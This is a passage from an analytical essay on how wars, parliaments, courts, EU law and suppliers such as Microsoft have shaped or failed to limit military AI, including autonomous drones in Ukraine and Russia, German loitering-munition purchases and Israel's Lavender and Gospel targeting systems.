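Human control would have offered little protection here. A pilot might have avoided the wall, but people had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city. Local officials say Russia has aimed its test drones at petrol stations and military recruitment centres. The officials have since put up about 240 miles of netting and placed plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

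### Ukraine's drone makers and their main customer

More than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with AI, according to ministry figures in UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*. The state's online marketplace, Brave1 Market, lists 46 AI products, including modules for recognising and following targets. Many are small computers, with software installed, that fit several kinds of drone. The military lets companies train their models on selected battlefield data inside a protected system, so manufacturers depend on the ministry for data as well as orders.

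One maker's refusal would restrain very little, because a unit could attach a rival's module to the same drone. A Ukrainian company also has less reason to refuse than Google or Anthropic did, because its staff live under Russian attack.

Foreign suppliers have more power. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister for the first half of 2026, persuaded Elon Musk to switch off Starlink internet terminals that Russian troops were using, according to NPR's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* (2026). Anthropic had no such power over the Pentagon. Ukraine also depends on Starlink, which pilots use to control the Hornet drone, but a steep dive can break the connection. Terminal guidance solves that problem and also prevents an enemy jammer or the company running the network from stopping the drone in its last seconds.

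China also has some leverage because it bans the sale of important drone and electronic components to Ukraine. CSIS lists this ban among the pressures that shaped Ukraine's own drone technology.

### Ukraine's rule against full autonomy

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous attacks and requires a person to verify the target, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* in the government-linked outlet UNITED24 Media. The article also states that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons, and CSIS found no definition of them in Ukrainian law. The prohibition is therefore most likely an internal rule, which the ministry can change without asking parliament. It is still stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which lets senior officials approve such weapons.

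It is unclear how well the rule has held. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who founded a Ukrainian drone company, says that about two years ago ten quadcopters near Bakhmut searched part of the front and attacked whatever their software recognised. Nobody could watch or intervene. Piloted drones flew in afterwards and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. This is a manufacturer's claim, made without video at an event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. It is also unclear whether the prohibition already existed or somebody made an exception.

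Kokhanovskyy also said that the ministry's prohibition had prevented wider use and that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. If he is right, the rule has kept a working weapon out of general use during a war, which is more than most limits in this field have done. But a manufacturer has a reason to blame a rule rather than admit that its drones weren't ready.

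Fedorov has since told The New York Times that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system on fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza reports no known deaths from these tests. The ministry may allow an exception for trials, but a trial against a real enemy depot is also an attack.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that the rule would achieve much even if everyone obeyed it. He told UNITED24 Media that "human-in-the-loop" is "a nonsensical argument", because people under pressure defer to a fast and authoritative machine. This is a good objection to software that suggests a target for someone to confirm, but it is less convincing for terminal guidance, where the pilot finds and marks the target before the software takes over.

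### Parliament, courts and the press in wartime

Ukraine's parliament has power over who runs the ministry. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov, who had been in office for six months, and appointed an acting minister to serve until parliament could confirm a permanent one. A member of parliament from Zelenskyy's party told NPR that Fedorov had clashed with generals and that his conscription reforms were controversial. ProTV's *Comentatorii militari ruși pro-război jubilează după înlăturarea lui Fedorov* reports that Fedorov publicly accused the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, of blocking modernisation, and that people demonstrated to keep Fedorov in office.

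A public quarrel of this kind is hard to imagine in wartime Russia. But public pressure in Ukraine currently favours speed. The demonstrators wanted to keep a minister who pushed for more drones and faster change, and none of the reported complaints against him concerned autonomous weapons.

Outsiders watch the ministry's spending more closely than its software. Fedorov introduced reforms to make arms purchases more transparent, and the ministry has a Public Anti-Corruption Council. In late September, the council's deputy head said on the radio that the change of minister had caused no critical disruption because Fedorov's team had stayed, according to NV's *Defense ministry operations remain steady as Fedorov’s team stays on* (2026). Honest purchasing makes weapons more reliable but doesn't limit what they may attack.

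No Ukrainian court appears to have ruled on autonomous weapons. Journalists have provided more scrutiny than the courts, because Ukrainian manufacturers, officers and ministers talk to them. The public knows about the Bakhmut claim and the Crimean tests because Ukrainians described them. Most of what is known about Russia's self-targeting drones comes from wreckage that Ukraine has examined.

### Threat or institutions

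| | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Stated position | Humans stay in the loop for now | A person must verify the target |
| Terminal guidance | In use | In wide use; the goal is every frontline drone |
| Reported self-targeting | V2U drone from 2025; Molniya tests from May 2026 | One maker's claim about 2024; tests in Crimea in 2026 |
| Reported targets | Petrol stations, recruitment centres | Soldiers and a truck; fuel storage and military equipment |

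The two countries look much alike on autonomy itself, which suggests that the threat matters more than the institutions. Both adopted it in response to jamming. But they also copy each other, so they aren't independent cases. Babel describes Russia's Rubicon as partly a response to Ukraine's drone units.

But the two countries do not face an equal threat. Russia could end the pressure on its army by withdrawing, whereas Ukraine is fighting for its existence with fewer soldiers. If threat were the only cause, Ukraine should be well ahead of Russia by now. Ukraine's rule against full autonomy may have held it back. If so, institutions matter, but their effect is hard to see because Ukraine also faces the greater threat.

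A simpler explanation is that self-targeting drones don't yet work well enough for either side. CSIS blamed immature technology in March 2025 for the absence of full autonomy at the front. In September 2026, the expert in UNN's article still warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. In the game, c is low for terminal guidance, where a pilot has picked the target, and still high for a drone that searches by itself. That would explain why both armies use terminal guidance in combat and have mostly only tested drones that search by themselves. The restraint would also weaken each time the software improves.

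Institutions make a clearer difference to accountability. Ukrainians can learn what their ministry is testing, protest about who runs it and expose corrupt purchases, while Russians can do very little of this. Ukraine also appears more restrained in choosing targets, but the two countries' different war aims probably explain much of that, and nearly all the evidence comes from Ukraine. So far nobody has used Ukraine's openness to impose a tighter limit on autonomy than the ministry chose for itself.

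That limit is unlikely to survive if Ukrainian leaders decide they need autonomous weapons to avoid defeat. They made a similar choice in 2025, when Ukraine moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Ukraine's allies may be better able than its parliament to preserve the limit. The European Union signed deals in July 2026 to boost Ukrainian drone production, and it could make human control a condition of further support. The ministry would then have to weigh the military gain from dropping the limit against the loss of money it needs to build drones.

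## Europe: parliaments, public debate and the military exemption in EU law

The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, restricts many civilian uses of AI and bans a few, but it does not apply to military AI. If the EU demanded human control of Ukrainian drones, it would be going further than its own law. Most limits on European military AI therefore have to come from national governments and parliaments. Germany offers the most evidence, because its politicians argued for years about arming drones and its parliament votes on individual weapons contracts.

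### What "exclusively" military means

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems insofar as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 2*). The exemption covers companies as well as armed forces.

Recital 24 of the law's preamble, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties the exemption to each use of a product. A product can therefore have civilian uses and still be exempt in its military use, despite the word "exclusively". For example, a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage could be exempt when used for military purposes but not when used for civilian ones.

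| What happens to the program | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company builds it only for an army | No |
| The army's program goes to the police, even temporarily | Yes, and whoever uses it for policing must make sure it complies |
| A company sells it to both armies and police | Yes, the company must comply, but the army's own use stays exempt |
| An army takes a program built for traffic control and uses it to find targets | Not to the army's use |

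The last row matters most for military AI because much of it starts as a civilian product. A company may have to document and test its model before selling it to a hospital, but the Act does not stop an army from using the same model to choose whom to attack.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that an earlier, vaguer draft of the exemption did not settle whether it covered systems that companies develop for armies on their own initiative, or military work without lethal force, such as peacekeeping. The final text largely settles the first case by exempting military activities regardless of who carries them out. Peacekeeping is still hard to classify, because the preamble counts humanitarian purposes as civilian, and the same soldiers might both guard a convoy and hand out food.

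### Why member states wanted the exemption

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The AI Act's preamble adds that international law is a more suitable framework than a product regulation for governing the use of lethal force.

Governments also wanted to avoid judicial review. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) describes a long dispute between them and the EU's Court of Justice, which reads security exceptions narrowly. In 2020 the court held that the national security exception covers only what the state does itself, and that EU law applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field EU law regulates. The AI Act's exemption also covers private companies, so it arguably contradicts that ruling, and the court could still narrow the exemption.

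The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, already excluded systems built only for military purposes. Member governments then widened the exemption to cover national security. Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* that the text they agreed in November 2022 reflected the wishes of several member states. France pushed hardest for exemptions, according to Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, which draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings. But the investigation mostly concerns police and border surveillance, and there is little sign that anyone fought hard over weapons.

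International law is only a partly convincing justification for exempting military AI from the AI Act. The laws of war limit whom an army may attack, whatever weapon it uses, but they have no equivalent to the Act's detailed requirements for data, documentation and human oversight before a product goes on sale. Most European states have a treaty duty to review whether new weapons are lawful, but each state reviews its own weapons and few publish the results. The exemption therefore removes an outside check on reliability as well as on use.

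### Which other law still applies

Data protection law can still apply to some military AI. Verfassungsblog argues that if an army's system uses personal data collected by a phone company, earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice bring that processing back under EU data protection rules and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Convention on Human Rights also binds every member state and does not exclude national security. These laws mostly protect people inside Europe. The data protection rules do not cover a system that processes only the data of people outside the EU, who are the people a European army is most likely to target.

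The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, comes closer to limiting use. Its 2021 regulation bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over attacks on people, though a government can still build the same weapon with its own money.

The AI Act may also affect armies indirectly. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls military exemptions "porous" in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, because civilian rules shape the products that armies can buy. A supplier that sells to both police and armies has to make either two versions of a product or a single compliant one, and a second version may not be profitable. Some armies could therefore end up with better-documented software. This effect would not extend to companies that sell only to armed forces, which include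 most makers of AI-guided drones.

### Germany's argument over armed drones

German troops in Afghanistan used unarmed surveillance drones from 2010. Conservative defence ministers wanted armed ones to protect patrols. Opponents, many of them in the Social Democratic Party (SPD), feared that remote killing would make force easier to use, and pointed to American drone strikes on suspected terrorists far from any battlefield.

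In 2018 the two sides agreed that Germany would lease the Heron TP, an Israeli drone that can carry missiles, but without the missiles. Under their coalition agreement, parliament would decide separately on weapons after a thorough legal and ethical assessment. The defence ministry held public debates in 2020, and a parliamentary committee heard experts that October. Several of the SPD's own defence specialists came to support arming the drones.

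The SPD blocked the purchase anyway in December 2020. Its co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said that the debate had not gone far enough and that the line between protecting soldiers and killing by joystick was very thin. Fritz Felgentreu, the party's defence spokesman, resigned from that post in protest. The conservatives would not overrule their coalition partner, so a small group of SPD leaders could stop a weapon that the defence minister wanted, even though no law or court had blocked it.

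The block lasted 16 months. In April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the parliament's budget committee approved missiles for the Heron TP. The SPD had already accepted armed drones before the invasion, in a November 2021 coalition agreement with the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats. The agreement allowed them to protect soldiers abroad, under binding and transparent conditions, and rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely outside human control. The usual explanation for the change is the invasion, which made the question much harder to reopen but can't be the whole reason.

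The stated purpose has also changed since then. On 4 November 2026 the committee approved a supplementary purchase of weapons for the Heron TP, which the ministry justified by deterrence and the defence of NATO, according to CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt 6 weitere Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2026). The article says the drones can be used with weapons from now on, which suggests that no armed Heron TP had entered service since the 2022 approval. If so, procurement has delayed the armed drone for far longer than the SPD's block did.

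### What the budget committee decided in 2026

The German government must get the consent of parliament's budget committee for any defence contract above €25 million. Few parliaments examine purchases this closely. In December 2025 parliament approved Uranos, an AI system that helps the German brigade in Lithuania analyse reconnaissance data. The army was also testing loitering munitions, a type of attack drone.

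On 25 February 2026 the committee approved the first of these, the HX-2 from Helsing and the Virtus from Stark Defence, two German start-ups. Each received a first order worth about €268 million. According to Defense News' *Once-reluctant Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026), such a weapon flies to an area, analyses its sensor data with AI and proposes targets to a distant operator. Once the operator approves one, the weapon locks on and dives. Under the Pentagon's directive, this weapon would be semi-autonomous as long as the operator actually picks each target.

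The committee attached several conditions.

- It capped orders at €1 billion per company. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that the ministry's plans would have allowed €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark.
- It required the ministry to report on progress and spending.
- It required a new vote before the ministry could order more.

The contracts themselves also let the government cancel if a drone fails its qualification tests.

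Accounts differ on when the new vote is required. Security.Table, a German briefing service, wrote in *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* that it is required only above the €1 billion ceiling, which would let the ministry spend more than €700 million extra per company without asking. The German press agency's report, in Swissinfo's *Deutscher Parlamentsausschuss billigt Kamikazedrohnen für Militär*, says that any further quantities require a vote. The second account seems more likely, because the left-wing newspaper junge Welt, citing Reuters, reported in April that members wanted to approve every order (*Ankauf von Rheinmetall-Kampfdrohnen für bis zu 2,4 Milliarden Euro geplant*).

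The cap limits spending much more than the number of drones. The first order is for 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus drones, according to the newsletter Großwald, in *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. Each HX-2 costs about €63,000 and each Virtus about €123,000. At those prices, €1 billion for each company would still buy about 24,000 drones in total, and the ministry never planned more than a five-digit number.

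None of the reported conditions concerns autonomy. The defence ministry promised that a human would always keep control of the attack, as naanoo reported in *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt Beschaffung von "Kamikazedrohnen"*, but the committee doesn't seem to have made this a term of its approval. Much of the public argument was about the small stake in Stark held by Peter Thiel, an American billionaire who has written that freedom and democracy are incompatible. Some members worried, with reason, about who owned the drone's maker, but what the drone may do once an enemy jams its link got far less attention. Russia and Ukraine have both responded to jamming by letting software carry out more of the attack.

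### Faster testing, with a way out

German Defence Minister Boris Pistorius skipped the usual development and trial cycles for these drones because of time pressure, according to a Der Spiegel report cited by Tassev (2026) in *Frische Milliarden für Rheinmetall*. Soldiers will test the drones while training with them. The ministry also classed them as munitions rather than aircraft, which makes certification easier, according to *Stark und Helsing erhalten Zuschlag* in the newspaper taz.

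The early trials gave reasons for caution. DroneXL reports that in October 2025 all 17 of the HX-2's test flights for the German military succeeded, while the Virtus missed its target in all four attempts with British and German forces. The two companies still got first orders of the same size. Four misses prove little by themselves, since a drone that hits half the time has a one in 16 chance of missing four in a row. According to a briefing from Kyiv, the HX-2's hit rate under Russian jamming was 36 per cent, which Helsing denies.

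The military briefly held back an order from Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, when its drone reportedly disappointed in early tests. By mid-April the committee had approved a Rheinmetall contract as well, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Haushaltsausschuss genehmigt Drohnen-Kauf für Bundeswehr* (2026).

In terms of the two-state game, the ministry was skipping tests to field the drones sooner, and the committee reduced the danger by keeping the right to stop paying. This is a sensible compromise if members use that right. But when they vote on later orders, a brigade in Lithuania will already have the drones, and cancelling will be harder than refusing at the start would have been.

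### Britain: rules inside the ministry

The British parliament approves defence spending in large annual sums rather than voting on each weapon, and no committee can reject a particular drone. Britain's air force flew armed Reaper drones over Afghanistan from 2008, while German soldiers there had none. The two countries were allies facing the same enemy, so the difference came from their politics.

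The British Parliament's committees can investigate military AI. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. It found that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" with military AI. The committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life, and lead efforts to ban AI in nuclear command. The government replied in early 2024 and declined to adopt a definition. Lords reports are not binding, so the refusal put no vote or funding at risk.

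The ministry's own rules are more demanding. JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI from November 2024, covers military AI in general, including software that only advises an officer, a category the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. Each main branch of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks as well as technical ones. The most serious risks go to the ministry's top officials or to ministers.

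A minister must then decide whether to accept such a risk, and JSP 936 leaves that decision open. British policy requires "context-appropriate" human involvement, which is about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the minister has to judge how much involvement is enough. JSP 936 mainly covers reliability, and the ministry wrote it and can change it.

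### Whether public opposition survives a rival

Parliaments might restrain military AI more firmly if voters demanded it, and polls suggest that voters would. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans that 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 26 per cent supported them. In a 2018 Ipsos poll across 26 countries, 61 per cent of respondents opposed them.

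These polls asked about the weapons without mentioning what a country might lose by giving them up. A survey experiment can test whether mentioning this loss changes people's answers. It gives randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same weapon, so any difference in their answers comes from the description.

Michael Horowitz, who later led the Pentagon's revision of its directive, ran two such experiments on Americans and published them in 2016 as *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Respondents also became much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. These results weaken the hope that public opinion will hold a limit in place, because governments can nearly always say that others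 are developing such weapons or that the weapons would protect their own troops. The German ministry, for example, told the public in 2026 that loitering munitions lower the risk to soldiers.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka on why people object to autonomous weapons, found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they thought the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. It found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove the opposition. If this is right, many people who say they oppose autonomous weapons want something closer to a rule requiring reliability.

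Both experiments used American respondents and short written scenarios, so they are weaker evidence about Germans, whose history has made many of them warier of military force. Still, German politics moved the same way. The Russian threat has largely pushed aside the old objections to lethal drones, according to *Lawmakers in Germany approve deal for military attack drones*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Andreas Schwarz, who handles the defence budget for the SPD, told Defense News, "We have to adapt to the realities that exist in the world."

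### Did the delay do harm?

No parliament in these cases permanently stopped a military AI programme. The SPD delayed armed drones by 16 months counting from its block, or by most of a decade counting from the first serious proposals. The budget committee attached conditions in 2026, nearly all about money and performance. The British parliament neither delayed a programme nor attached conditions, and the EU's legislators exempted military AI entirely.

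Critics say that the German delay left the army unprepared. Swissinfo's report says the army had long seemed behind in armed drones because of earlier political decisions. The delay most clearly affected the soldiers in Afghanistan, who had to rely on allies for armed air cover. They came home in June 2021, before parliament had approved any missiles for the drones meant to protect them.

It is less clear that the delay weakened Germany against Russia. The Heron TP is large and slow, and modern air defences could shoot it down quite easily. The weapons that matter most in Ukraine are small and cheap, and the SPD's block did not cover them. But the long argument probably discouraged officers and companies from working on armed drones of any kind. Azerbaijan's use of loitering munitions against Armenia in autumn 2020, only weeks before the block, had already shown how effective such weapons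 could be.

Waiting also has military advantages when a technology changes this fast. Pistorius himself said in February that nobody knows whether drones will still dominate in five years. Tassev says the committee set its cap because a drone that is modern today may be useless within months. A parliament that makes the ministry buy in stages may keep it from stockpiling weapons that become obsolete.

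Defenders of the delay say it produced clearer rules, and they are partly right. The debate forced every later defence minister to promise human control in public, and it led the 2021 coalition to reject fully autonomous weapons in its coalition agreement. But that agreement expired with the government that signed it, and the ministry's promise is not law. Germany still has no statute specifying when a person must approve an attack. The budget committee could make such a requirement a condition of its next approval of loitering munitions, and the ministry would have to accept it to get the money.

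## Israel: foreign cloud companies and a wartime military

The Israeli army expanded its use of AI targeting within weeks of 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel. German politicians, by contrast, had argued for years before parliament approved armed drones. Israel is a democracy with a supreme court and a press that publishes leaks, but the best-documented refusal came from an American company, Microsoft. In September 2025, it switched off services to an Israeli intelligence unit that reportedly used them to store Palestinians' phone calls. The unit had apparently already moved the calls elsewhere.

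### What the Gospel and Lavender do

The Israeli army's two main AI targeting systems are the Gospel, which marks buildings, and Lavender, which marks people. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call.

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, describes the Gospel, a system that processes intelligence and recommends places to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. Its account is based on seven unnamed current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One former officer said that a person looks at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Each target's file includes the number of civilians an attack will probably kill. Under an order called "Collateral Damage 5", officers may attack any target if that number is five or fewer.

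The army's spokesperson said in November 2023 that the Gospel produces targets "at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official claimed that this did minimal harm to non-combatants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its AI produced 100 a day during the fighting in May 2021.

That speed meant the supply of targets no longer limited the bombing, as it had, unplanned, in earlier wars. According to the intelligence sources, the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks of bombing in 2014 and after 10 days in 2021. In 2023 it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021.

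+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who served in the war, also unnamed. They describe a process with roughly these steps.

1. The army gives the software data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The software learns what these people have in common. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests features such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.
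3. It looks for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100.
4. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.
5. An officer checks the name.
6. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerts the army when the person enters the family home.

The Israeli army (IDF) disputes most of this account. The table compares the officers' main figures with the IDF's statements, most of which come from a reply to The Guardian that the IDF published.

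| What the officers reported | Who reported it | The army's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of the six | The system is "simply a database", not a list of people whom the army may attack |
| About 20 seconds of human review, to check that the target was a man | One senior officer, "B." | An analyst must independently verify every target |
| About 10 per cent of those marked were not militants | Several, citing the army's own check of a few hundred names | The army has no AI that identifies militants or predicts who is one |
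| 15 or 20 civilian deaths permitted for each junior militant | Two | Commanders assess each strike individually and reject excessive harm |
| More than 100 permitted for some senior commanders | Several | The same |

### How far to believe the officers and the army

Fortune (2024) could not verify the Lavender claims, and nobody outside the army has published records that would settle them. The officers' accounts also differ, possibly because they served in different units at different times. B. said that the permitted number of civilian deaths fell from 15 to five after a week and then rose again, while another officer remembered a limit of 20 for most of his service. A third said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. A separate press investigation carried by NZ Herald, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, also found that the army had greatly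 raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept.

The army firmly denies having an AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, but this is its least convincing denial. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described such a system in a lecture at Tel Aviv University. The tool found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads, and that people made the final decisions. The army could reply that this was a different tool, but it could not say that it has never had such a system.

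The two sides' accounts of human review may differ because one describes the army's rules and the other describes what officers did. The army's directives require an independent check. B. said that officers did thorough checks at first, then stopped once the system seemed to be right most of the time. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that reviewers hurried because they were tired, trusted the machine too much and were under pressure to approve many targets.

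The check that B. described would catch few mistakes. The army assumed that Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no female fighters, so a woman's voice on the phone indicated an error. But B. said that most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and these men would pass the check.

Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours. A hundred analysts spending ten minutes on each name could have finished in about eight working days. Ten minutes might still be too little to establish who somebody is, but the figures suggest that the army chose short reviews and that the length of the list didn't require them.

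If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. The true number could be higher. B. said officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. The software then marked more police officers and civil defence workers.

However, better software would have removed only part of the danger to civilians. In 100 strikes on junior militants, a 10 per cent error rate means ten attacks on the wrong person, while a maximum allowance of 15 civilian deaths per strike permits up to 1,500 other deaths. Commanders set that maximum, and it would have been the same if Lavender had made no mistakes. A reliability rule could reduce the number of mistaken attacks, but only a limit on use, such as a ban on bombing family homes to kill junior militants, could do much to reduce the other deaths.

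### Legal advice, courts and public pressure

Israel had once accepted a military disadvantage to spare civilians. In 2002 the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, who led Hamas's military wing, killing him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. The strike caused uproar in Israel and abroad. A year later the army bombed a meeting of several Hamas leaders, using a bomb a quarter of the size to spare people nearby, and the leaders escaped. The Israeli journalist Shlomi Eldar attributes the choice of bomb to the Shehade case, according to +972 Magazine.

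The Supreme Court ruled in December 2006 that a targeted killing is neither always lawful nor always forbidden, and that the army needs well-founded information about the person beforehand and an independent investigation afterwards. The judges had in mind individual operations against people whom intelligence officers had studied. If B. described the practice correctly, a 20-second check of a man's voice is hard to reconcile with those requirements.

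The army's lawyers seem to have been closer to the decisions of 2023. Under the earlier rules of the military's International Law Department, the army could kill a militant at home with civilians present only if he was senior. One officer told +972 Magazine that the department had never before given "sweeping approval" for so many civilian deaths per target. The IDF maintains that its legal policy did not change during the war. At least one precaution did change. Warning shots on roofs used to give residents time to leave, but the air force's chief of staff told reporters that they suited "rounds" of fighting and "not war".

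Like the Pentagon's testers, these lawyers serve the commanders whose plans they check, and outsiders rarely see their advice.

Israeli journalists did the most to make these systems public, and the mainstream site Ynet relayed the Lavender report when The Guardian published it. It is less clear whether the publicity changed what the army did. Officers said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets in family homes. They gave American pressure as one reason, and one said the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war in Lebanon. By then, most of Gaza's homes were also damaged or destroyed, which made software that tracked people to their homes less useful.

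### How Microsoft came to switch off its services

TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* reports that Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, and that the company set aside a separate area of its cloud platform, Azure, for the unit. From 2022 the unit reportedly stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls there every day. Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit planned to store.

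Leaked Microsoft documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said that officers used the calls to prepare air strikes and could combine them with the army's AI targeting systems.

The Associated Press reported on the Israeli army's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud in February 2025. In April, a Microsoft employee interrupted a speech at the company's 50th anniversary, and Microsoft fired her and another protester. In May, the company announced that reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. By late September, a dozen employees had been fired or arrested after protests, according to The New Arab.

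On 6 August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on the stored calls. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review, supervised by the law firm Covington & Burling, and noted that its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence for parts of the reporting, and that Microsoft had therefore "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

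Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, explained that the reviewers read Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents, and that nobody opened the customer's files. Such records can show that a ministry is renting an enormous amount of storage in the Netherlands, but not whose voices are on the recordings. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see. A shareholder proposal from IPJC (2026) treats this as a failing, because Microsoft learned of the misuse from the newspaper and not through its own human rights checks.

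A supplier that cannot see how its customer uses a product can enforce its terms only when somebody leaks, as with Anthropic's limits on Claude. The protests made the subject hard for Microsoft to ignore, but they had been going on for months when the company cleared itself in May. The change came just after the press published specific evidence, including some of Microsoft's own documents.

### What continued, and where the calls went

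Microsoft kept most of its business with the Israeli military. Its final report of June 2026, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, states that the company still provides the defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. The company also still helps protect Israel's networks from attack.

Unit 8200 probably kept its archive despite the cut-off. The unit appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks after the story. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services instead. Neither Amazon nor the army commented, and it isn't publicly known whether Amazon received the data. The unit also lost some AI services, but the effect is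 unknown.

The unit switched clouds much faster than the Pentagon replaced Claude, which took seven months. Moving stored recordings to another cloud is simpler than rebuilding software around a different model, and the unit had warning from the August story.

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left in May 2026 after an inquiry into the subsidiary's dealings with the defence ministry, and managers in France took over temporarily. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that headquarters wanted to know whether the subsidiary had been open about how the ministry used Azure. Microsoft has since promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that the final report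 mentions neither the departures nor what the stored data contained.

A footnote in that report describes a more direct kind of control. In the weeks after 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help in finding hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. This is the sort of case-by-case power that Emil Michael accused Anthropic of wanting over the Pentagon, although Microsoft exercised it only for special assistance outside its normal contract.

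### Writing a refusal out of the contract

Google and Amazon reportedly could not have done what Microsoft did. In 2021 they signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. Microsoft is not part of it. The fact-checking site Misbar (2025) reports that Israel made two unusual demands, which came to light through documents leaked from its finance ministry and people familiar with the negotiations. The first forbids the companies to restrict how Israel uses their products, reportedly even when a use breaks the companies' own rules.

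Suppose a newspaper shows that an army unit is storing a whole population's phone calls. Microsoft's ordinary commercial contract binds the ministry to its terms of service, so the ministry would be in breach and Microsoft could suspend the service. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google and Amazon would have nothing to enforce against the ministry. If either company suspended the service anyway, it would itself be in breach, and Israel could claim damages.

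The best time for a government to obtain such a term is before anyone has a reason to refuse. Israel obtained it while companies were competing for a large contract, more than two years before the war in Gaza. The Pentagon tried to change Anthropic's terms after coming to depend on Claude, and the dispute went to court.

A contract can't bind a foreign court, which might order a company to hand over Israeli data and forbid it to tell Israel. The second demand is that the company reveal such orders through coded payments. According to The Wire, the company would send Israel a sum in shekels based on the foreign country's dialling code. An American order would mean 1,000 shekels, because the code is 1, and an Italian one 3,900, because the code is 39. The payment wouldn't stop the court from getting the data, but it would alert Israel, which could then protest or move its remaining data.

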